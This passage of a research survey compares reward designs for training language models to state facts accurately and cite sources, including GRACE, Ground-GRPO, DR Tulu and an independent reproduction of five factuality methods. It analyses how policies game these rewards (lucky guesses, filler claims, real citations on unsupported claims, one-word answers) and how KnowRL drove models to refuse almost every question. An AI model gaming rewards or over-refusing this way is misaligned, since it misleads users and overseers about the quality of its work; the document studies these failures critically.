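| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 75.0 | 55.5 / 73.4 | 54.9 / 73.2 | 64.1 / 68.7 |
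| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 79.4 | 60.3 / 78.0 | 62.7 / 76.2 | 70.8 / 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 79.9 | 64.9 / 81.1 | 63.8 / 80.7 | 72.5 / 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 / 67.7 | 63.0 / 80.6 | 62.6 / 81.0 | 70.4 / 79.0 |

Calibration-aware training raised precision by 7.5 to 10.6 points, while the two rewards raised it by at most 2.5. Recall fell by 1 to 6 points on the Qwen3 models. It rose on Llama, but slightly more with either reward, so calibration-aware training probably doesn't explain that increase. F1 was 3.3 to 3.9 points higher than with the better of the two rewards.

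The comparison favours the new method in some ways. The method was trained on answers that GPT-5 had rewritten, and GPT-5 also did the final scoring. The two rewards also did far worse here than in the papers that introduced them.

Recall probably understates how much detail the answers lost. The Qwen3 models' answers became 56% to 63% shorter, but recall stops rising once an answer has $K$ supported claims, so an answer can lose supported claims beyond $K$ without scoring lower. The scores also don't show how often the models made a claim vaguer rather than leaving it out.

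Supplying evidence had a much larger effect than training the model to judge its own reasoning. Retrieved passages raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies from 39.9 to 84.4. Calibration-aware training added 10 points without passages but only 2 with them.

### Rewarding a warning that evidence is missing

*GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check whether retrieved passages contain the answer, using a reward given in stages. An output in the right format gets 0.5 points. It gets another point for choosing correctly between answering from the passages and warning that they are insufficient. A wrong choice ends the scoring at 0.5. If the model correctly chooses to answer, it gets further credit for how closely its quoted evidence and its answer match the reference versions.

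The researchers replaced the supporting passages in about half the training examples with distractors, some closely related to the question. This prevents the model from scoring well by always making the same choice.

The reward still favours answering. Let $s$ be the probability that the passages are sufficient, and $c$ the expected credit for quotation and answer. Answering has an expected reward of $0.5 + s(1+c)$, and warning has $0.5 + (1-s)$, so answering is better when

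$$s > \frac{1}{2+c}.$$

If full credit for content is worth 1 point, a model that is sure of earning it should answer whenever the chance that the evidence is sufficient is above one third. An unsupported answer also loses no more points than an unnecessary warning.

The table shows results on QASPER, whose questions are about research papers, and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. The first figure in each cell is the share of answerable questions the model got right, according to a language-model judge. The second is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model gave a warning or declined to answer.

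| Model | QASPER | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 78.8 / 42.2 | 89.5 / 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on the same data | 62.3 / 67.3 | 84.1 / 44.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, TrustAlign | 36.8 / 61.0 | 11.5 / 96.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARENA | 73.5 / 20.7 | 90.5 / 38.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3 / 74.9 | 91.6 / 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 70.6 / 30.7 | 27.4 / 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1 / 74.5 | 88.9 / 44.6 |

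TrustAlign, which trains on preference pairs, made the model decline almost every question on HotpotQA. Any set of pairs that often favours abstention carries this risk. ARENA's reward does not account for missing evidence, and its model usually answered even when evidence was missing. GRACE gave Qwen3-4B the best balance of the methods in the table. With Llama, however, it halved the share of unanswerable HotpotQA questions on which the model gave a warning, which may reflect the reward's bias towards answering. On QASPER, that share more than doubled.

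GRACE also has no intermediate option like "the 1880s". When the passages are insufficient, the model may give an answer from memory after its warning, and the reward doesn't check that answer. If the passages didn't mention when Marrack retired, the model could say so, give 1911 as the year, and still get full points for that question.

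## Citation checks inside the training loop

GRACE's reward compares a model's quotations with reference passages chosen in advance. A research agent, a model that searches the web and writes up what it finds, chooses its own sources, so the reward has to check whatever the agent cites.

Suppose an agent writes that Edith Marrack was born in Falmouth. It could cite a book that doesn't exist, which a verifier can catch by looking up the source. It could cite an unrelated tide table, which the verifier can catch by comparing topics. It could also cite the newspaper report on her rescue, which doesn't include her birthplace, but the verifier has to read the report to find that out. Finally, the agent could produce "Falmouth" from memory and then cite the local-history page, which happens to contain the same answer. Detecting this takes an experiment, such as removing the page and checking whether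 the answer changes.

Judges don't always distinguish relevance from support. Leung and colleagues had six models label citations, and the models disagreed about relevance most often when a page was on the right topic but got the facts wrong.

### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. A program paired each cited sentence with its source and tried to open the link. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are the results for six of the models:

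| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Models that answer from memory often invent sources, but these agents could search, and the commercial ones nearly always cited pages that opened. Links that failed may still have pointed to real pages, because paywalls and blocked access also counted as failures. Cited pages that didn't support the claim were much more common than failed links.

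The support figures are rough. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including any that weren't meant to have a source. The judge may also have rejected good citations. In the table, it accepted 76.8% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims, so it rejected at most about 23% of that model's supported claims. If it was equally strict with GPT-5.4, at most 62% of GPT-5.4's cited claims had support.

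More searching lowered the share of claims that were supported. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for working links and relevant pages hardly changed. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts from different pages as the pages accumulate. Rewarding working links or relevant pages would therefore improve the best agents little, and would not correct their main fault, which is making unsupported claims.

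### Ground-GRPO and the price of a bad citation

WebGPT and GopherCite trained on people's judgments of answers with their sources attached. According to Leung and colleagues, Self-RAG instead trains a model to mark, as it writes, whether each citation supports the statement it accompanies. In 2024, *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* scored an answer's correctness and the quality of its citations separately.

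*Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (Sim, Pala and colleagues, 2025) describes Ground-GRPO, a training method that penalizes incorrect citations. The policy receives a question and a numbered set of documents. Each statement it writes earns 0.5 points if it contains one of the expected answers. If it does, a correct citation adds 0.5 points and an incorrect one subtracts 0.5, leaving a total of zero. A separate model checks whether the cited documents entail the statement. The policy also earns points for correct formatting.

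Training has two stages. In the first, the policy trains on 300 questions, all of which the documents can answer, so that it learns to find answers and cite them. In the second, it trains on 3,000 questions, half of which the documents can't answer. Refusing an unanswerable question earns up to 1 point, depending on how closely the wording matches a standard refusal. Attempting an answerable question earns 0.5 points plus the credit for its statements. Refusing an answerable question or attempting an unanswerable one earns only the points for formatting.

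Let $s$ be the probability that the documents contain the answer, and $c$ the expected credit for statements if they do. Attempting the question is better than refusing when

$$s(0.5 + c) > 1 - s, \quad\text{or}\quad s > \frac{1}{1.5 + c}.$$

A policy that is sure of giving one correct, well-cited statement should attempt the question if $s$ is above 0.4. A policy that finds answers but always cites the wrong document gets $c = 0$, which raises this threshold to 0.67 and makes refusal more attractive.

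Sim and colleagues also tested the method on ExpertQA, whose questions were not in the training data. The documents contained answers to about 31% of these questions, a figure inferred from the published scores. The table shows each model before and after both stages. The reasoning versions write out their thinking before answering.

| Model | Questions attempted (%) | Answer score | Refusal score | Citation score |
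|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98 → 98 | 35 → 33 | 26 → 26 | 53 → 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99 → 29 | 37 → 30 | 26 → 71 | 54 → 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 → 100 | 36 → 19 | 34 → 24 | 48 → 48 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 82 → 69 | 39 → 34 | 42 → 53 | 41 → 52 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 83 → 53 | 40 → 40 | 44 → 61 | 43 → 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 98 → 45 | 33 → 38 | 27 → 64 | 23 → 39 |

All three reasoning models improved at both citing and refusing. Of the other models, only Qwen3-8B improved at both, and its answer score fell. Llama-3.1-8B ended up attempting every question, possibly because the first stage never rewards a refusal. If all the answers in a GRPO group attempt an unanswerable question, they all get the same zero for refusal, so the second stage can't teach the policy to refuse. Still, using both stages gave better overall scores than using the second alone in seven of nine comparisons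 on the other datasets.

In theory, the reward also encourages the policy to list guesses. The 0.5-point penalty applies only to statements that contain an expected answer, so a statement without one is not penalized even if it is false and has a bad citation. When Sim and colleagues applied Ground-GRPO to models already trained on GPT-4's answers, however, scores fell by 7 to 10 points on a dataset that asks for lists. They suspect that the strict reward instead led the models to give one or two safe items when the documents contained more.

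### Citation-aware rubric rewards, step by step

Agents that search the open web often train on puzzles with a short answer and several clues. The usual reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, so an agent that checks one clue and guesses correctly also earns full reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward for showing that the cited pages support the clues.

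Imagine the question "In which town was the medal-winning keeper of a lighthouse first lit in the 1880s born?" Before training, a language model identifies the things that the agent has to find, which are the lighthouse, the keeper and the town. It then turns the question into statements about them:

1. The lighthouse was first lit in the 1880s.
2. The keeper worked at the lighthouse.
3. The keeper won a medal.
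4. The keeper was born in the town.

Scoring the agent's final response takes three steps. A judge first checks that the response names everything a statement refers to, here Carrow Head, Edith Marrack and Falmouth. The judge then puts the names into the statements and checks whether the cited pages, taken together, fully support each one. Finally, a program starts from the answer and follows the links between supported statements that share a name. The citation score is the number of statements the program reaches divided by the total number of statements.

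If the response cites the local-history page and the newspaper report, it has support for statements 2, 3 and 4. Statement 4 links Falmouth to Marrack, and Marrack links to the other two, so the score is 0.75. If it instead cites the lighthouse page and the newspaper report, statements 1 and 3 have support, but neither statement mentions Falmouth, so nothing links to the answer and the score is 0.

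Each step closes a loophole. If the agent invents a name that fits a clue, the cited pages must still support it. The linking step rules out real people and places that satisfy separate clues but have nothing to do with the agent's answer. The judge reads at most 20 cited pages, to stop the agent from citing every page it finds in case one helps. It takes their text from the record of the agent's searches, so an invented address has no text. But because the judge pools the pages, it doesn't detect a citation attached to the wrong sentence. It also doesn't check any claim in the response that isn't one of the statements, such as the year Marrack retired.

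The citation score then joins the ordinary reward. With $O = 1$ for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one,

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,O + \alpha\, O\, \hat{C}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3,$$

where $\hat{C}$ is the citation score divided by the highest one in the GRPO group. A correct answer gets between 0.7 and 1, depending on its citations, and every wrong answer gets 0. An agent that reports honestly what it found and draws the wrong conclusion therefore scores the same as one that made everything up. Both score the same as "I don't know", while a lucky guess with no evidence gets 0.7.

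The citation term in the reward discourages lucky guesses mainly on questions that the agent already gets right. Suppose that two of eight answers are correct, one with full evidence and the other a guess with none. Their advantages are +2.10 and +1.30, and the six wrong answers get −0.57 each, so training reinforces the guess. If all eight answers are correct and half are guesses, the guesses get −1 and the others +1.

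Zhang and colleagues tried giving the citation reward to wrong answers as well. Accuracy dropped, because wrong answers got positive advantages when few answers in a group were correct. Their 4-billion-parameter agent scored 13.3% on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, compared with 17.5% when only correct answers could earn the reward.

The larger agent has 30 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy on BrowseComp with searches and reasoning limited to 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. The other columns cover a subset of questions that all three versions solved, with an average of 10.1 statements each.

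| 30B agent | BrowseComp, 64k | BrowseComp, 128k | Statements with every name given | Also supported by cited pages | Also linked to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 20.5% | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 16.0% | 18.9% | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| With citation-aware reward | 17.9% | 24.8% | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

At 128,000 tokens, the agent trained with the citation-aware reward scored 24.8%, compared with 18.9% for the agent trained with the ordinary reward. Part of this 5.9-point gap arose because the ordinary reward made the agent worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The citation-aware reward improved the starting agent's score by 4.3 points. The agent trained with the ordinary reward also cited fewer pages and supported fewer statements, which fits the researchers' observation that it learned to stop once it had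 a likely answer.

Removing the linking step lowered the smaller agent's BrowseComp score from 17.5% to 15.1%, and removing the check on names lowered it to 16.5%. Zhang and colleagues don't report a run with only the citation check removed, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from checking sources and how much from making the agent work through every clue.

### A score for every claim in a report

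A long report has no single correct answer to base a reward on. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write such reports. The reward came mainly from rubrics that a language model updates during training. For part of the training, it also included a score for the citations for each claim.

When DR Tulu cites something, it wraps the claim in a tag with the label of a search snippet. For each cited claim, a judge gives a recall $r$ of 1 if the snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. The precision $p$ is 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if not. For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether it needs a citation. If it does, its recall is 0, and if it doesn't, its recall is 1. Uncited claims always have a precision of 1. The reward is

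$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6 \times \text{average of } \frac{2rp}{r+p} \; + \; 0.4\,v,$$

where $v$ is the share of cited labels that belong to real snippets. (A claim with $r = p = 0$ scores 0.)

Here is how it would score four sentences about Carrow Head and Edith Marrack:

| Sentence | Recall | Precision | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse was first lit in the 1880s (citing a page that says so) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
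| Marrack started in 1889 (citing the local-history page, which gives no date) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Marrack retired in 1911 (no citation) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No braver keeper ever lived (no citation) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.5 and every label is real, so the reward is 0.7, even though two of the three factual claims have no support.

Uncited facts score zero, so the policy can't avoid the check by leaving out citations. But a factual claim with a useless citation also scores zero, so attaching a real snippet to an unsupported claim scores no worse than leaving it uncited, and scores better if the judge wrongly accepts the citation. Ground-GRPO's penalty discourages this, at least for statements that contain an expected answer. Sentences that need no citation get full marks, so the policy can raise its average by padding a report with opinions and transitions, or by replacing precise claims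 with remarks too general to need a source.

Shao and colleagues describe another exploit, copying snippets word for word to raise citation precision. They guard against it with the changing rubric. At each step, a language model compares the policy's answers and can add criteria that penalise bad habits it finds. In a small test on one question, such criteria reduced irrelevant computer code in the answers. Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of what these criteria can suppress, but they don't measure copying.

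*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same citation reward, including zero recall for uncited facts, but adds several safeguards. Invented labels and very short cited phrases lower the formatting part of the score, which stops the policy from earning credit by tagging single words. Citations also earn more if the report spreads them out and uses at least six different sources. This bonus stops at six, so citing dozens of pages earns nothing extra, but it still rewards adding four sources to a report that needs only two.

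DeepRubric's judge is lenient about details. Under its instructions, a statement is "fully supported" if the snippet backs most of its information, and "partially supported" if more than half has support and a small part is missing or contradicted. A relevant snippet with partial support gives a claim score of 0.67. An invented year in an otherwise accurate sentence may therefore lower that sentence's score by a third, or not at all.

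Citations make up only a fifth of DeepRubric's total reward, which also includes rubric coverage, formatting and use of the search tools. In a report with 20 claims, changing one claim from unsupported to fully supported raises the total by just 0.006.

Even so, citations improved during training. The table shows scores on a test that asks for summaries of scientific literature. The middle two DR Tulu rows come from Zhu and colleagues.

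| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu, after 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| DR Tulu, after 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| DR Tulu, final version | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| DeepRubric, before reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 61.4 |
| DeepRubric, after 140 steps | 91.5 | 72.2 |

Shao and colleagues ran the one experiment that isolates the citation reward. They trained DR Tulu from its step-650 checkpoint for another 650 steps, once with the citation reward and once without. The average score on four benchmarks was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it. On the literature test, where citations count towards the score, it scored 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. They had also switched the reward off after step 650 in the main run. Citation precision stayed at about 90, while recall fell by 4.5 points between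 step 1,000 and the final version.

The citation reward was therefore unnecessary in the later part of training. The experiment doesn't show whether it was needed earlier, because both copies had already trained with it for 650 steps. The policy may have learned to cite during that period and continued to do so afterward. Running the first 650 steps without the reward would show whether it was needed then. Zhu and colleagues tested different ways of writing rubrics but kept the citation reward the same throughout, so their comparisons don't show its effect.

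### Training a model to find the source

All of these rewards check sources an agent has already chosen. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model to choose the right source. The model reads a passage from a scientific paper with one citation hidden, searches an index of papers, and selects one as the missing citation. The reward is 1 if the selected paper matches the hidden citation and 0 otherwise.

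Training on 350 passages raised accuracy on 299 new ones from 49.4% to 59.8%. The model can select only papers that its searches have returned, so it can't invent a reference. Choi and colleagues removed each passage's source paper from the search results so that the model couldn't cheat by reading that paper's bibliography.

This reward treats the authors' choice of citation as correct, so a different paper that supports the passage equally well scores 0, and a match scores 1 even if the cited paper doesn't support the claim. The researchers present the method as a first step, to be followed by a check for support.

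### Whether better citations meant fewer false claims

Ground-GRPO's answer score measures how many of the expected answers a model gives. It fell or stayed level in five of the six models tested on ExpertQA, including three whose citations improved. Those three may have made fewer false claims, since they also attempted fewer questions, but none of the results above measures how many false claims a model's answers contained.

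The table for the citation-aware rubric reward is closer to a direct count. Before reinforcement learning, the agent gave every name but cited no adequate support for 1.8 statements per question. That number was 2.2 with the ordinary reward and 1.6 with the citation-aware one. However, these statements come from the question, so they are true whenever the agent has identified the right people and places. The count excludes claims the agent adds on its own, such as a date.

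DR Tulu's citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6, so a larger share of its claims were supported by their citations. The policy could have achieved this by dropping made-up claims, by adding citations to true claims that had none, or by writing more claims that were easy to source. The published scores don't show which of these happened. Some of the judging was also generous. One of the evaluation prompts that Shao and colleagues used tells the judge to count a source as supporting a claim when only its title is available, if the title seems relevant.

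None of these rewards tests whether the agent relied on the page it cited. If an agent answers from memory and its memory is wrong, it often won't find a page that agrees, so a support check still catches many of its errors. The check misses cases where the agent finds one bad page that agrees with its answer and ignores several good ones that don't.

The best evidence about false details comes from a test of rubrics rather than citation checks. Zhu and colleagues took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each with plausible errors. Rubrics with evidence attached to their factual criteria scored the original above the altered version 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics that a model wrote after searching with the question. The experiment didn't test whether a policy trained on this reward makes fewer errors. An average rubric has only about four factual criteria,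 so only the citation reward, worth 0.006 points per claim, checks most of the details in a long report.

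## Whether the published gains survive independent testing

The teams that designed these methods reported most of the gains described so far, and each team chose its own model, test questions and verifier. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods: FLAME, FactAlign, the three-part reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, and two methods called KnowRL and FAITH that train on short questions. They rebuilt each method in its original setting, then applied all five to one model and ran the same tests. They could not completely reproduce any method's published results. In the shared tests, only two improvements over the untrained model were significant, and one of these was small while the other was an artefact of very short answers.

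### KnowRL and FAITH

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained two reasoning models with GRPO. A correct answer gets 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also gains or loses a point for its format, and gets up to 1 more for the share of facts in its reasoning that a knowledge base supports. Without the format and fact rewards, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $3p - 1$, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if $p > 2/3$.

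On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, one model's wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% after training, and its refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The test had 300 questions, so these percentages mean the model got five right both before and after training, and improved only by guessing less.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, ask a model each training question six times. A question counts as known if at least one answer is right, and the model counts as honest if all six answers mean the same thing. The prompt then tells the model in words which of the four combinations applies, and the reward is

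$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}] + R_{\text{state}}, \qquad R_{\text{state}} \in \{+2, +1, -1, -2\}.$$

The second term adds the same amount to every answer to a given question, so it can't change which answer the policy should prefer. The rest of the reward depends on whether the answer is right, and a refusal gets nothing.

FAITH also has a second model that retrieves Wikipedia passages and corrects the answer. With both parts, Llama-3-8B reached a precision of 74.3% on three datasets. Precision here means the share of "known" questions that the model answers correctly, so "unknown" questions can't lower the score.

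### Rebuilding each method

Amatya and colleagues compared their results with the published ones using each method's own measure:

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, FActScore on biographies | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| FLAME, win rate over ordinary fine-tuning and DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign retrained, change in F1@100 | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL's released model, accuracy on SimpleQA questions it attempted | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
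| *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH without retrieval, change in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

FLAME's developers released no code or trained models, so Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it on Llama-2-70B. The rebuilt model's biographies scored 2.6 points higher on FActScore than those from ordinary training, compared with a published difference of 5.6. The rebuilt model scored higher because ordinary DPO lowered FActScore from 53.9 to 51.6, while training with factuality pairs left it almost unchanged. This independently supports the idea that ordinary preference training increases unsupported detail. The claim that FLAME does not reduce helpfulness did not hold up, though the substitute reward models and a newer judge may be partly responsible.

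FactAlign's released model showed the clearest gain that held up in independent testing. On 190 prompts, it averaged 12.0 unsupported claims per answer, down from 14.7 for the Llama model it was trained from, and 32.4 supported claims, up from 30.5. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points with web search as evidence and by 3.1 with Wikipedia. The retraining that failed to reproduce the gain used a smaller model and omitted the general-purpose preference data that FactAlign mixes in. In the original paper, omitting that data also removed the gain.

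KnowRL's result reproduced, but the score is misleading because it counts only the questions the model attempts. The released model refused 93.0% of 500 questions, up from 10.2% before training. Before training, it attempted 449 questions and got nine right, for a score of 2.0%. After training, it attempted 35 and got two right, for a score of 5.7%.

Refusal rates also reached 97% to 100% by the end of four of Amatya and colleagues' own KnowRL runs. Two of these runs used the learning rate in the released settings, which is ten times the one in the paper. The other two skipped the initial fine-tuning stage. A fifth run included that stage and used the paper's settings, and its refusal rate stayed near 0.2%. The reward favors refusal whenever the model is less than two-thirds sure, but whether training leads to near-total refusal depends heavily on the initial fine-tuning and the learning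 rate.

The reproduced FAITH model almost never refused, as one would expect from the formula, although the method classed between 17% and 56% of the questions in each dataset as unknown. In the published results, the full system gained about 10 points and the version without retrieval gained only 1.2, so most of FAITH's improvement seems to come from retrieval. Amatya and colleagues left retrieval out of their test because its training data was unavailable at the time.

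### Five methods on one model

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and scored long answers with VeriScore. A language model then removed supported claims that didn't address the prompt. The table shows averages for 490 biographies:

| Training | Claims | Supported | Supported and relevant | Precision | Precision after the relevance filter |
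|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| Three-part reward | 25.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

These are the results for 248 factual requests from users:

| Training | Claims | Supported | Supported and relevant | Precision | Precision after the relevance filter |
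|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 19.9 | 15.9 | 61.8% | 49.1% |
| FLAME | 26.6 | 18.2 | 14.5 | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| FactAlign | 28.1 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 59.8% | 48.4% |
| KnowRL | 33.1 | 20.8 | 16.9 | 58.2% | 47.1% |
| Three-part reward | 25.4 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 62.4% | 47.1% |
| FAITH | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1% | 9.7% |

FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because its answers contain very few claims. Among the methods that write full answers, only the three-part reward produced a significant gain, raising F1 on biographies after the relevance filter from 0.325 for the untrained model to 0.342. This F1 treats 20 supported claims as enough ($K = 20$), and the gain is no longer significant at $K = 23$. KnowRL made biographies significantly worse.

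Two methods made the model much worse on short questions. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 41.6% before training to 23.1% with the three-part reward and 17.0% with FAITH. On SimpleQA, training with the three-part reward cut the share of questions the model refused from 81.2% to 41.4%. Correct answers rose from 3.4% to 5.2%, but wrong answers rose from about 15% to 53%.

The reward explains little of this change, even though it gives almost nothing for an abstention, because nearly all of the change happened before the reward was used. After the initial fine-tuning alone, the model already refused only 41.6% of SimpleQA questions and scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA. The same is true of all four methods that Amatya and colleagues tested in this way. Reinforcement learning or DPO changed short-answer accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and no difference from the fine-tuned model was significant.

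### Filler, one-word answers and refusals

Amatya and colleagues conclude that models trained on these rewards learned format, length or brevity instead of accuracy. One model, trained with the three-part reward's precision term, scored well by adding filler. Asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, it said it had no information, then explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on precision, but would have scored 0 if it had stopped after the admission. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. This run omitted the relevance bonus, but the bonus is worth at most 0.1, and a second run that included it produced much the same results.

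These examples prove that filler increases the reward, but not that this training taught the model to write it. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported ones gives 1.4 filler claims per biography for the untrained model and 1.1 after training with the three-part reward. On users' requests, the figures are 4.0 and 4.4. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained filler, the lowest share among the methods that wrote full answers. The filter also overstates the amount of filler. In the human audit, where both annotators agreed, only 55% of the claims it had marked irrelevant were irrelevant. The original paper's comparison of reward terms is better evidence that models learn filler from such a reward.

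FAITH's one-word answers likewise come mainly from its training data. Biographies averaged 274 words before training and 3 words after fine-tuning on short reference answers, and the average was still 3 after reinforcement learning. The reward doesn't discourage such short answers, since its check accepts an answer that matches only part of the reference.

Very short answers also make precision hard to interpret. On users' requests, most of FAITH's answers contained no checkable claim, and Amatya and colleagues gave those a precision of zero. Excluding them raises FAITH's precision from 10.1% to 78.1%. FLAME has a milder version of the same problem on SimpleQA. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5% because the model refused more questions, while accuracy over all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%.

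### What the null result covers

The shared comparison used one 8-billion-parameter model and trained each method once, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary between runs. Amatya and colleagues also trained only small adapters, which are sets of added weights, and froze the rest of the model. A method that needs larger changes to the model may not work when only adapters are trained.

The limits matter most for the three-part reward. The original researchers trained all the model's weights for roughly 3,700 steps, while Amatya and colleagues trained only an adapter for 400. In their first run, the average reward rose only from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, while single batches varied by up to 0.9. Because the reward barely rose, we can't tell from this run what happens when a policy learns to raise it. Amatya and colleagues predicted before measuring that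 the gain would be far below the published one, and they say the result applies to their run and not to the method.

The shared comparison was also unfair to FLAME in one respect. FLAME is meant to train a model on its own writing, but in this test Llama-3.1-8B learned from answers written by people and by Llama-2-70B.

Scoring errors could also hide small gains, because VeriScore often rejects supported claims. These methods probably don't reliably improve a model at modest cost.

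### Other groups using a VeriScore reward

Other groups have trained with a VeriScore reward at larger scale or on other models, and their results conflict. Here is biography precision before and after training in four studies:

| Study | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Reason for Factuality* | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 47.1% |
| Amatya and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1% | 34.2% |
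| *Only Say What You Know* | Llama-3.1-8B | 41.4% | 44.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 48.3% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-8B | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 18.1% | 38.9% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-4B | 26.3% | 23.1% |

The choice of model alone can't explain why the gains vary, since every model in the table has one large gain and at least one result near or below zero. Neither can the choice between precision and F1, because all these figures are precision. The studies use different evidence and verifiers, which is probably why the same untrained model starts at 24% in one study and 31% in another, but each study scored its model the same way before and after training.

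The short training run is the most likely reason that Amatya and colleagues found so little, since their policy's reward barely rose.

For *Only Say What You Know*, the reward formula may matter more. It included a term for the number of supported claims, which Chen and colleagues seem to have left out. On the hard FACTORY questions, Llama's precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1% while its recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4%. The model had learned to write more, and its extra claims were less accurate. But Chen and colleagues also tried a version with this term, and precision still rose a lot, so the formula explains at most part of the difference. Less careful tuning of a rival method could explain the rest.

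*From Refuse to Richness* compared several rewards on each of two models. One reward replaced the three-part formula's precision term with a point for answers in which every sentence is supported. On average across four tests, it raised Qwen3-4B's share of fully supported answers from 21% to 31% and the number of factual sentences per answer from 16.0 to 19.9. The same reward raised the share for a Llama-based DeepSeek model from 21% to 50%, but reduced the number of factual sentences per answer from 19.4 to 8.9 and coverage of the requested content from 36% to 22%.

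In the same study, the share of fully supported biographies written from memory stayed near zero under every reward. The researchers blame the models' lack of knowledge, which this training didn't address. Grounding-aware rewards may work better when the model only has to stick to evidence it has been given. *KuaFu* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long records of users' behaviour, working from a compressed version of each record. Its reward model checks every answer against the full record for fabrication, omissions, wrong dates and faulty reasoning. On 1,000 questions, the fabrication rate fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, while completeness stayed at about 91.5%. The developers ran this test themselves, though human raters found the same trend.

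### What the laboratories disclose

Some developers describe their factuality rewards. *Baichuan-M3*, for example, explains how its medical model's factuality penalty varies with how well the answer performs its medical task.

Other reports give results without identifying the reward. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but the two released models may differ in size, data and much else. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists reducing hallucination among the model's "core training objectives". Neither statement specifies whether any part of the reward compared answers with sources.

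The news site Aigazine reports figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, a model OpenAI has since replaced. A grading model with web access rated 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims as incorrect, down from 1.5% for GPT-5.1, and 5.8% of its answers as having at least one major error, down from 8.8%. These rates are far below those in the biography tests, partly because the prompts imitate ordinary ChatGPT conversations instead of asking about obscure people. It is unclear from these figures what lowered the error rates, or whether OpenAI trained against a similar grader.

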